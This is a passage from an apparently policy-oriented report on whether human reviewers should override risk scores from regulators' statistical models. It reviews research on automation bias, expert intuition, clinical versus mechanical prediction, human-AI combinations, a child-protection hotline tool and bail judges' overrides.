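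Noise in reviewers' judgements can do harm even without bias. Suppose a model has scored 200 providers with an error rate of 20 per cent, and reviewers change 10 per cent of the scores for reasons unrelated to whether the scores are right. They will correct about four of the model's 40 errors and spoil about 16 of its 160 correct scores. Accuracy will fall from 80 to 74 per cent, even if the reviewers raise as many scores as they lower.

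The effect of a reviewer bias depends on which way the model errs. Lenient reviewers would improve the scores from a model that flags too many sound providers, but worsen the scores from one that misses poor providers. A regulator can measure noise by giving the same file to several reviewers, but it needs inspection results to find out whether they are too lenient.

### Following a wrong score and rejecting a right one

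Reviewers can also accept a computer's recommendation too readily, a tendency called automation bias. In another of Nesta's invented cases, Molly hears that a child has had bruises on her arms and legs for three weeks. The tool rates the risk as low, and Molly closes the case despite her misgivings. Kahneman and Klein thought that people should supervise any algorithm that replaces human judgement, but warned that these supervisors tend to become passive and less alert. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment behaved much as this would predict, spending less time on applications when they had a more accurate assistant.

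The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, in which people reject sound advice from a model because they dislike or distrust the model. Molly might resent the tool as an insult to her 15 years of experience and never read its reports. Such feelings can be strong when lives are at stake. LitCharts' study guide to Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* summarises his point that a child's death causes more outrage when it results from an algorithm's mistake than from a person's.

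Automation bias mainly leads people to leave a model's errors in place, while algorithm aversion leads them to replace its correct scores. Only aversion produces the harmful overrides that Griffiths describes, and it does so only if the model is good.

A panel could easily show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. Reviewers may pass a low risk score without much thought because nobody is likely to protest about it, whereas a high score for a well-known university is likely to start an argument. Training reviewers to challenge the model may reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion. However, Nesta notes that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can modify it slightly. A limited right to override might therefore lead inspectors to follow a good model more often than if they had no say.

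### What Kahneman's book supports

Griffiths cites *Thinking, Fast and Slow* for his claim that harmful changes outweigh correct ones, but gives no page. The closest match is the chapter on intuitions and formulas, where Kahneman follows Meehl in arguing that simple statistical rules usually predict better than experts do. Kahneman also says that people who overrule a formula because they think they know more about the case are wrong more often than they are right.

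That does support Griffiths if "outweighed" means "outnumbered". But Kahneman is discussing formulas that had proved better than experts, so his point does not apply to a hospital score that was wrong more often than it was right.

Kahneman also advises employers in this chapter to choose about six traits, score each candidate on each trait, add up the scores and hire the person with the highest total. He tells them to resist the wish to "invent broken legs" so that they can hire somebody else.

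But a story in the same chapter points the other way. In 1955, the Israeli army gave Kahneman, then a lieutenant with a first degree in psychology, the job of improving its interviews of combat recruits. The interviewers had been rating each recruit on a general impression, and their ratings were useless for predicting who would be a good soldier.

Kahneman picked six traits, including responsibility and sociability, and wrote factual questions about each, such as how many jobs the recruit had held and how punctual he had been. The interviewers had to score each trait from 1 to 5 before starting on the next, so that a good first impression would not influence the other scores. A formula would then produce the final score.

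The interviewers hated Kahneman's procedure, and one complained that he was turning them into robots. As a compromise, he told them to follow it exactly, then close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give one more score from 1 to 5.

After several hundred interviews, the army compared the scores with commanding officers' opinions of the soldiers. The total of the six ratings predicted these opinions much better than the old interviews had. To Kahneman's surprise, the intuitive score did just as well as the total. He later told Duke that it also added new information, so the two scores together predicted better than either alone. He gave them equal weight in the final formula, and the army was still using much the same system decades later.

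This complicates the objection, because experts' intuition improved a prediction that already had a structured score. But the army used intuition differently from how a regulator would use an override. The interviewers had met the recruits and collected the facts themselves, and they gave their intuitive score only after all the others. That score then entered the formula with a fixed weight, so no interviewer could set the other scores aside. A regulator could copy this by having reviewers rate staffing, leadership and complaints separately before giving an overall rating, and then using a set rule to combine that rating with the model's score.

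The story is limited evidence, because Kahneman gives no figures for how well either score predicted performance, and he measured success by officers' opinions, which could have had some of the same biases as the interviews. But it is an odd story to find in a book cited against expert intervention, and Kahneman's general lesson from it is that people should neither simply trust intuition nor dismiss it.

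### When experts' intuition can be trusted

Gary Klein started from a much more favourable view of experts. He studied the commanders of firefighting teams, who have no time to compare several options. They usually recognised the kind of situation they were in, thought of one plan, ran through it mentally and used it unless they saw a flaw.

Intensive care for newborn babies provides an even better case for context. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests were positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they knew, but researchers identified the signs by questioning them about particular babies. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, so a model built from the published signs would have left them out, and a nurse who overrode it would often have been right. The researchers then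 used the signs to train new nurses, much as a regulator might add its reviewers' reasons to its model.

Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting such intuitions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs reliably linked to later outcomes. People must also have had a good chance to learn those cues through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". An expert's confidence cannot replace either condition, because people without any skill can feel just as sure.

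These conditions help explain the findings of an earlier review by the psychologist James Shanteau. He found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance among clinical psychologists, personnel selectors and college admissions officers. Auditors appeared on both lists. They may be good at checking hard figures, such as the money customers owe, and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. A specialist can therefore know a lot about universities and still have no skill at predicting which ones will fail a review.

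### How regulators' work compares

Universities look like a bad place to develop that skill. Griffiths's indicators included no reliable cues. Experts might know of signs that nobody records, as the nurses did, but they would have had to learn them from cases. Somebody who followed all 13 failures in Griffiths's data would have seen fewer than two a year, with different causes and sometimes under different review methods.

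Reviewers can learn much more from general practices, because inspectors have found hundreds of poor ones and the Behavioural Insights Team's results suggest that valid cues exist. A reviewer who specialised in general practice could plausibly become skilled, although the same cues would also help a model.

Reviewers in every sector get slow feedback, whereas a fire commander sees within minutes whether a plan is working. Under HEFCE's rule, a reviewer who wrongly called an established university safe might have waited six years for the next review, by which time the university's managers and courses could have changed. If a reviewer's decision cancels an inspection altogether, the reviewer may get no feedback.

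Reviewers can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. In a milder version of this, inspectors who know that a panel was worried about a school may search harder and find faults they would have overlooked elsewhere, and the panel will then feel that it was right.

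Long experience may not correct such a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman describe experiments by Loren and Jean Chapman, who showed people patients' drawings alongside their diagnoses. Participants believed that suspicious patients often drew peculiar eyes, because the two ideas seem to belong together. They kept believing in such associations even when the material showed the reverse. A reviewer who expects rapid growth to go with poor teaching may remember the colleges where it did and forget the others.

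A correct prediction is also hard to define. In Andrews and colleagues, Griffiths asks whether a good university is one whose students find jobs, enjoy their courses, finish their degrees or come from a wide range of backgrounds. He also suggests that providers may learn to pass inspections in ways that have little to do with the results the data measure. A reviewer could learn to predict inspectors' verdicts without learning to recognise good teaching.

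Jeremy Brice, writing in the same collection, describes a civil servant at the Food Standards Agency who proposed testing a planned risk algorithm for food businesses by comparing its ratings with those that local officers gave from the same information. Agreement would count as success. This test would show whether the algorithm could imitate the officers but not whether either was right, and the officers would learn nothing about their own mistakes.

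Some parts of a reviewer's work come closer to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions. An inspector who visits care homes every week can form a suspicion on arrival and check it before leaving. A specialist in higher education can establish whether a university really teaches in small groups. These skills are useful, but predicting an inspection result from a file is a different task, and they may not carry over to it.

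The same difficulties affect the models. According to Kahneman and Klein, an algorithm works only if its designers have a suitable list of variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, many similar cases and conditions that will not soon change. Algorithms outperform people most when the cues are weak but real, because they detect small regularities and apply them consistently. University reviews had few failures, a disputed outcome and changing methods. These conditions should make a panel unreliable, and they also explain why the models failed.

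### Gigerenzer's defence of simple rules

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has criticised Kahneman and Tversky's approach for decades. Gigerenzer (1991) argued that many of the errors in their experiments shrink or disappear when the questions take a different form. People reason better about frequencies, such as how many out of 100, than about the probability of a single event. They also pay more attention to the base rate in the engineers and lawyers problem when they draw the descriptions at random themselves. If this is right, a regulator could improve its reviewers' judgement by changing the question. It could remind them that about seven in every 100 reviews end badly, then ask how many of 100 universities with a similar file would fail, rather than how likely one university is to fail.

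Gigerenzer also objects to treating heuristics mainly as a source of error. He argues that when data are scarce, a simple rule that ignores most of the information can predict better than a complex model. A rule with no weights to estimate avoids the overfitting that ruined Allen and colleagues' model for hospital trusts.

This argument applies well to regulators, because scarce data are one of their main problems. Griffiths's research on alternative providers suggests that a rule of looking first at small, young colleges with weak finances and no earlier review might work. But a simple rule, like an expert, needs at least one valid cue. Intelligent Monitoring gave every indicator the same weight, so it could not overfit in this way, yet its scores were still hardly better than chance.

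It is also a better argument for short rules than for panels. A reviewer who weighs everything in a long file is not using a simple heuristic, and a regulator that knows a good heuristic can write it down and apply it to every provider. Gigerenzer's view of intuition gives the reviewer a larger role. He calls intuition a form of "unconscious intelligence" that comes from years of experience in "We Know More Than We Can Tell", the opening chapter of his 2023 book *The Intelligence of Intuition*, and gives the example of a doctor whose hunch starts a deliberate search for the illness. An inspector with a bad feeling about a low-risk care home could likewise telephone the home or ask for its staffing records before deciding whether to change the score.

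## Studies comparing experts with formulas

Griffiths's objection relies most on a long line of studies comparing experts' predictions with those of formulas for the same cases. In the standard design, a researcher collects old cases with known outcomes, such as patients whose diagnosis is settled. Experts read each file and make a prediction, a formula produces one from recorded data, and the researcher checks which predictions were closer to the actual outcomes. In a fair test, the formula's weights come from cases other than the ones being predicted.

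Psychologists distinguish clinical prediction, in which an expert combines the information in their head, from mechanical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines it. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl count discussion with colleagues as part of the clinical method, so a panel that decides by discussion is making a clinical prediction. The distinction depends only on how the information is combined, so a formula that uses an interviewer's ratings is still mechanical prediction.

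### From Meehl to Goldberg

Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of clinicians with formulas in a 1954 book, and in every one the formula did about as well or better. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, credits him with making the comparison a central question in applied psychology. The best-known test is Lewis Goldberg's analysis of data that Meehl collected.

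In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) describes a study in which 29 clinical psychologists tried to tell psychotic patients, who have lost touch with reality, from neurotic ones, who are distressed but still in touch with it. The sample was 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics, about half of them psychotic. Each had filled in a long personality questionnaire that produced 11 scores. The psychologists saw only these scores and rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

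Goldberg had studied the same problem in *Diagnosticians vs. diagnostic signs* (1965). He compared 29 psychologists with a formula that adds three of the scores and subtracts two others, without weights. The formula's results had a correlation of 0.44 with the true diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The best psychologist reached 0.39, the typical one 0.28 and the worst 0.14. The average of all the psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35.

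The results behind these totals varied somewhat between hospitals. In one sample of 92 patients, the figure was 0.39 for the formula, 0.43 for the typical psychologist and 0.52 for the average of all the ratings. A regulator that tested its panel in only one region or year could easily get a result that did not hold in others.

Goldberg then did something odder. For each psychologist he worked out the weights that best reproduced that person's own ratings, without using the true diagnoses. He used these weights as a formula, and it usually predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist it imitated. An equation explains how this can happen:

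accuracy of judge = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Re measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, and Rs measures how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between the two sums' predictions. C measures whether the part of the judge's thinking that no weighted sum captures matches the part of the diagnosis that the best sum misses. The weighted sum that imitates the judge has an accuracy of G × Re.

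For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C 0.08. The first half of the equation comes to 0.24 and the second to a little under 0.05, which together roughly equal the psychologist's score of 0.28. The imitation scored 0.31. Departing from their own usual weights therefore lowered the psychologists' score by about 0.07, while their feel for subtler patterns raised it by less than 0.05.

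Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, identified rules behind the psychologists' intuition and showed that these rules did help to predict the diagnosis. The psychologists knew something that a simple sum left out, but they applied their knowledge too unevenly to predict better than the sum.

### Dawes and equal weights

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at Oregon, showed that a useful formula takes little work to build. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he compared judges with several kinds of formula, including some with random weights and some with equal weights. Each indicator only had to count in the right direction, so that better exam results, for example, always counted in a student's favour. The table gives each method's average correlation with the outcome.

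| Outcome predicted | Judges | Imitations of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' marks, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' marks, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teaching staff | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

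Random weights did about as well as the imitations, so the judges' own sense of which indicators mattered most was adding little. (The judges' figure in the bottom row is shaky, because an admissions committee had kept changing its rating scale and only 23 of the 111 students could be used.)

Exact weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same indicators tend to be strongly correlated. Even if two indicators are unrelated, a total that gives double weight to the first has a correlation of 0.80 with a total that gives double weight to the second. When there are few cases, fitted weights can do worse than equal ones. Dawes put the minimum for fitting weights at 15 or 20 cases per indicator. By that standard, Allen and colleagues' regression on 57 hospital indicators needed at least 855 trusts, but England had 156.

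Dawes argued that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. He describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival when a formula combined them.

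### The meta-analyses

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour. It found that mechanical prediction was on average about 10 per cent more accurate than clinical prediction, and substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis.

James Montier, the investment strategist whose book Griffiths cites, reports in The Hedge Fund Journal's *Painting by Numbers* that of 136 studies, 64 clearly favoured the formula, 64 were roughly ties and eight favoured the experts. On average, the experts were right in about 66.5 per cent of cases and the formulas in about 73.2 per cent. The formulas' 10 per cent advantage is therefore relative, and the absolute gap is just under seven percentage points.

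*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a later review of mental health practitioners, found much the same. It combined 92 results from 67 studies carried out over 56 years and showed a modest overall advantage for statistical methods. The advantage was 13 per cent in the most rigorous group of studies.

This is good support for Griffiths's claim that experts are "at best, equally as good" as simple models, if the claim describes the usual result. But experts did better in eight studies, so the claim is not always true.

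### Experts who can see the formula's answer

A panel reviewing risk scores can see the formula's answer. Most of the studies above did not test experts in that position, and neither did the experiment with 29 psychologists. Griffiths relies on Goldberg's 1968 article and Montier's book for the claim that experts who can see the formula's answer still do worse than the formula alone.

Montier's *Behavioural Investing* first appeared in 2007, two years before the date Griffiths gives. Montier had already made the argument in a research report, which Greenbackd's *Intuition and the quantitative value investor* (2010) dates to 2006. The report summarises earlier research and contains no new test of experts who see a model. Griffiths cites both Montier and Goldberg, but Montier relies on Goldberg for the same point, so the two citations are less independent than they look.

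According to Montier, psychologists who received the predictions of Goldberg's formula still did worse than the formula, though he does not say by how much. He concludes that people who adjust a model's predictions expect to improve them but often make them less accurate. He also describes designing and testing a model for allocating investments, then overriding it when its results turned optimistic because he felt he knew better. The model outperformed him for about 18 months. He acknowledges that this is only an anecdote.

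Montier also cites a study by Leli and Filskov, who gave clinicians test results from people who might have brain damage. A formula classified 83 per cent of new cases correctly. Without the formula, inexperienced clinicians classified 63 per cent correctly and experienced ones 58 per cent. When they saw the formula's output, the inexperienced group rose to 68 per cent and the experienced group to 75 per cent.

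Montier says that both groups remained significantly less accurate than the formula. But the summary quoted by Alpha Architect (2013), apparently from the same research, describes the formula and the clinicians who used it as "statistically comparable". This may only mean that the study was too small to confirm a gap of eight points. Either way, the study is weak evidence that experts make a good model's predictions much less accurate.

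Seeing the formula raised the experienced clinicians' accuracy by 17 points, a large benefit for a clinic where a clinician will always make the diagnosis. They were still eight points less accurate than the formula alone, so a clinic that could use the formula by itself would lose accuracy by involving them.

### Beating the human or beating the better of the two

Research on people working with AI now provides far more evidence on this question than the older studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision, as in the QAA's proposal.

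They call it augmentation when a combination of human and AI does better than the human alone, and synergy when it does better than either the human or the AI alone. They measured each with Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the typical spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Human and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
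|---|---|---|
| the human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| the better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| the better of the two, where that was the human | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

The top row shows that people usually decided better with the AI than without it. On average, however, the stronger of the two would have done better still alone. The bottom row shows that where people were better than the AI, they did better with its help than either did alone.

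One of the pooled experiments used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and people using the AI 69 per cent. In identifying birds from photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and people using the AI 90 per cent. To raise accuracy from 73 to 90 per cent, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 photographs. With the hotel reviews, they replaced more of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones than they corrected.

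Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment. This hypothesis fits the results. If it is right, a regulator could test a proposed panel by having its members judge some old files without the scores. If they do worse than the model, they will probably also choose the wrong scores to override.

Combinations of people and AI did not do significantly better when the AI explained its answers or stated its confidence, or when the participants were experts. The kind of task did matter. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as a reviewer does with "high" and "low", the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.27). In tasks such as writing, the combination did better than either alone (g = +0.19), although that difference could be due to chance.

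The average also combines very different results. About 98 per cent of the variation between them is not due to chance, and the researchers could explain only some of it. Most of the experiments took place on purpose-built platforms, where participants did not risk being blamed if a hospital turned out to be dangerous.

In the 2025 experiment on detecting deception, people working with a strong model also did worse than the model alone. AI systems have become much more capable since the last of the pooled experiments in 2023, so there are presumably more tasks now in which the AI is more accurate than the human and giving the human the final say lowers accuracy. However, a better algorithm does not help a regulator whose data contain no signs of failure.

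### Objections to the comparisons

Defenders of expert judgement have long complained that the studies deprived experts of their usual information. The psychologists in Goldberg's study, for example, never met the patients they assessed. A hospital inspector would know that a hospital has a new chief executive and closed a ward in March, and would reasonably expect this knowledge to help them beat a formula.

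Researchers reply that extra information has often failed to help. In a study of parole in Pennsylvania that Montier describes, a specialist interviewed each prisoner before a board made its decision. The board's ranking of the prisoners had a correlation of 0.06 with reoffending. A formula based only on the type of offence and the number of past convictions and prison rules broken had a correlation of 0.22.

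Montier also describes what happened when the Texas legislature made a medical school take 50 more students at short notice. The school had already filled 150 places from the top 350 of its 800 interviewed applicants, and the only applicants still available had ranked between 700th and 800th at interview. The two groups did equally well, and 82 per cent of each qualified as doctors. All 800 had already been selected on academic results, which probably left little for interviewers to find.

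This reply does not fully answer the objection. Montier reports that the experts had more information than the formula in all eight studies that favoured them. He thinks the formulas would very probably have won with the same information, but that is a guess. Dawes claimed more cautiously that no study had shown clinical judgement to be superior when both sides used the same codable information. Supporters of expert review can accept this, because they want panels to contribute information that nobody has coded.

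Another complaint is that researchers chose outcomes that suited formulas, such as marks or diagnoses, and avoided the deeper qualities that experts care about. But Meehl chose the task with the psychiatric patients because clinicians believed it depended on complicated patterns that simple addition would miss. Dawes saw no reason to think that experts would be better at predicting outcomes in the distant future, and noted that critics had had 25 years to produce an example. The complaint also applies less to regulators, because a panel's job is to predict an inspection result, which is as easy to record as an exam mark.

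Nearly half of the 136 studies found no clear difference in accuracy between experts and formulas. Some psychologists count these ties as wins for the formula because formulas are usually cheaper, but an expert who only matches a formula might be worth keeping for other reasons. Equally accurate experts and formulas may also make different mistakes. If a panel and a model are each right about 70 per cent of providers but misjudge different ones, a good way of combining them could be more accurate than either. The studies cannot settle whether combining them would help, because they report how often each was right but seldom which cases it got wrong.

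People can also go on disliking a formula that performs well. Dawes knew of a hospital in Michigan that tried Goldberg's formula and dropped it because it made obvious errors. Nobody had found a clinician who did better, but a formula's errors are often easy to see, and nobody had to list the errors the clinicians made.

### Whether the findings transfer to regulators

In an earlier article for an LSE magazine, Griffiths supported his doubts about expert panels by citing hundreds of studies in fields from medicine to the price of Bordeaux wine. The comparison with university regulation is flawed because Griffiths's own study of QAA reviews found no formula that usefully predicted which universities would fail. The wine formula, by contrast, explained 83 per cent of the variation in prices using the age of the vintage and three facts about the weather.

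The research comparing experts with simple models provides very little evidence about how expert review will affect a score with no predictive power. Such a score is no better than a coin toss, which is also a simple model, and nobody believes that hospital inspectors or the psychologists in Goldberg's study could never beat a coin.

It also does not show that they will improve such a score. Vaccaro and colleagues found a benefit when humans were stronger, but those people were demonstrably good at the task. The QAA's models predict so poorly that someone could do better and still predict failures too poorly to be worth paying.

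The findings apply much better to general practices and schools, where recent models have predicted inspection ratings fairly well. A reviewer with a file and a score from one of those models is in much the same position as the clinicians who had a good formula for detecting brain damage. The evidence favours leaving the score unchanged unless the reviewer has a decisive fact that the model lacks, as in a broken-leg case.

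Most of the studies concerned individual people, and a hospital trust is much more complicated to judge. In the nearest comparison, which Dawes describes, Robert Libby gave 43 bank loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 per cent correctly, and only nine officers did better. But half of these firms failed, compared with about 7 per cent of the universities in Griffiths's data, and insolvency is a far more definite outcome than poor teaching.

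The CQC's Intelligent Monitoring also gives reason to doubt Dawes's account of what experts do well. The CQC built it much as he would have advised, by consulting people who knew the sector about the indicators and giving them all equal weight. It was still wrong about hospital trusts more often than it was right. Crude scoring of the indicators and errors in the inspections may partly explain this, but the people consulted may also not have known which signs mattered. If so, a panel drawn from the same profession would review the scores with the same mistaken beliefs.

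## Records of overrides in working systems

Most comparisons of experts with formulas used old files, so the experts' mistakes did no harm. Some organisations have records of what happened when staff could depart from a score in real decisions. These decisions concerned families, defendants, job applicants and stock, not hospitals or schools, and individuals made most of them, sometimes with a supervisor's approval. Applying the results to a regulator's panel therefore requires inference. But like a panel, these staff had a score in front of them, a real case to decide and more cases waiting.

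### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

The strongest evidence in favour of reviewers comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. Staff at its child-protection hotline take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, produced by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. One model estimated the chance that the authorities would later remove a child from home, and another the chance that somebody would report the child again. Staff saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the family. A removal score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory" flag, and staff then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

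For more than a year, some of the scores were wrong because a fault in the database queries gave the models zeros in place of parts of some families' histories. Most of the errors were small, but some were large. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as a natural experiment, since it would be unethical to give staff wrong scores about children on purpose. They compared the score that staff had seen with the score the tool would have shown if it had read the data correctly.

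Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. If they had just followed the tool, they would have investigated cases with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not that score was right. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because the agency went on to offer services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other families investigated.

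Staff were worse at overriding scores that were too high. They investigated 57 per cent of the cases given a mandatory flag by mistake, compared with 66 per cent of all cases with that flag.

Besides the score, the staff knew what the caller had said and could open county records with hundreds of details about each family. These records still showed the correct history when the models were reading zeros. Many of the staff had also done the job before the tool existed, so they were used to reading the records for themselves. The tool gave them a number without explanation, and De-Arteaga and colleagues could not tell whether the lack of explanation helped. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded staff that they didn't need to check the records.

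A fuller analysis by the same team, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), supports the main result but shows that the fault did not affect families at random. Those whose scores were too low may have been at higher risk for other reasons, which staff would have noticed anyway. In the 41 cases with a false flag, staff seemed more likely to investigate than in similar cases without a flag, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. This suggests that some staff obeyed a wrong instruction, but 41 cases are too few to be sure.

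The researchers had outcomes only for the families that staff chose to investigate, so they limited their analysis of outcomes to those cases and made no assumptions about the rest. They could therefore check whether staff had good reason to investigate a family with a low score, but not how many of the families that staff did not investigate needed help.

The "right" score in both papers is the one the tool would have shown with the correct data. The staff noticed that a model was using bad data, which is probably easier than noticing that a properly working model has given a family the wrong score. A regulator's reviewers might be similarly good at spotting that a hospital's figures are missing or out of date, but that would not make them good at deciding which correctly calculated scores to change.

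Officials in Maryland sometimes miscalculated recommended sentences, and these errors also affected the sentences judges gave. Fogliato and colleagues cite research by Bushway and others which found that judges became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high. The hotline staff, by contrast, were best at catching scores that were too low, so reviewers may mainly notice the kind of error they already fear.

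### Racial gaps in who was investigated

Hotline staff also overrode correct scores, and this affected Black and white families differently. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. After the county supplied better data, the team repeated the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

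| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, first analysis | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20 |
| Staff with the tool, first analysis | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Tool alone, corrected data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool, corrected data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The gap was much smaller under the staff in both analyses. Part of the difference in the corrected data may be because the imaginary policy would have investigated more children overall. Fogliato and colleagues made a fairer comparison by comparing the staff with the tool at the same investigation rate. The gap between cases with and without a Black child was then 15 points for the tool alone and 9 for the staff, the same as before the tool arrived. The staff therefore seem to have prevented the tool from widening the gap, but they did not narrow it from its earlier level.

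A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were better, and the evidence on accuracy is inconclusive. In the first analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51.0 per cent of children and the staff for 46.5 per cent. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4 per cent for the tool and 50.4 per cent for the staff. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

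The measure of accuracy was also rough. The team counted an investigation as correct if the authorities removed the child within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months. A decision not to investigate counted as correct if neither happened. But an investigation can affect whether the authorities remove a child. When the tool and the staff disagreed, the researchers had to judge the tool's decision by what happened after the staff did the opposite.

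Cheng and colleagues also watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors, who explained why they overrode the tool. They thought it gave too little weight to the new allegation and too much to a family's past contact with public services. In one broken-leg case, the tool gave the maximum score of 20, but the child was already in custody, so a caseworker saw no point in an investigation. Other overrides were closer to a standing correction, because several staff believed that the tool generally scored poor families who relied on public services too high. If they were right, the county could make the same correction in the model.

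Hotline decisions also involved several people, as panel decisions do. A caseworker made a recommendation, a supervisor made the final decision, and colleagues in nearby cubicles often joined in on difficult cases. The researchers suspected that this helped cancel out individual biases, but they did not test it.

Elsewhere, though, discretion has helped widen racial gaps. Fogliato and colleagues describe research by the economist Alex Albright, who found that Kentucky judges making bail decisions overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This contributed to a wider racial gap in who went to jail. In another child-protection setting, *Better Together?* (2025) found that giving staff a score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Whether overrides make a system fairer seems to depend on both the flaws in the score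 and the habits of the people overriding it.

### Bail judges

The largest study of judges' overrides supports Griffiths much better. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analysed 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The judges decided whether each defendant would be released or held in jail until trial. By law they could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new offence. An algorithm scored this risk using inputs such as age, criminal record and current charges, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain.

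A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one because more defendants are free to commit it. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, for example, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores.

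The judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Nine out of ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70 per cent of all the judges would have done better if they had chosen their overrides at random.

These estimates face the selective labels problem again, because they depend on how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody could observe. The researchers dealt with this by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges largely at random. The judges therefore saw similar defendants, but they released different shares of them. If one judge released almost everyone below a certain risk score, the behaviour of those defendants was a good guide to how everyone below that score would have behaved. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates for all the judges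 and extended the trend to a release rate of 100 per cent. Without the random assignment, the data would have been consistent with anything from none to 98 per cent of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

A regulator could assign files to its reviewers at random and use a similar method, but it would need a lot of files. The bail judges had heard about 600 cases each on average, and the researchers could still only estimate how many of them were good, not reliably identify which ones. A regulator whose reviewers each see a few dozen providers a year has little chance of identifying its best reviewers from their results.

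CVs would not have been a reliable way to identify the better judges, who had much the same experience, politics and demographic characteristics as the others, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who seemed similar. They seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm did not have. In a survey about setting money bail, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

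The weaker judges were also more easily swayed by dramatic events. After another defendant allegedly committed a serious violent offence while on release, they jailed more people with low risk scores, but misconduct among those they released did not detectably fall. The availability heuristic predicts this sort of mistake.

### Offenders' risk levels

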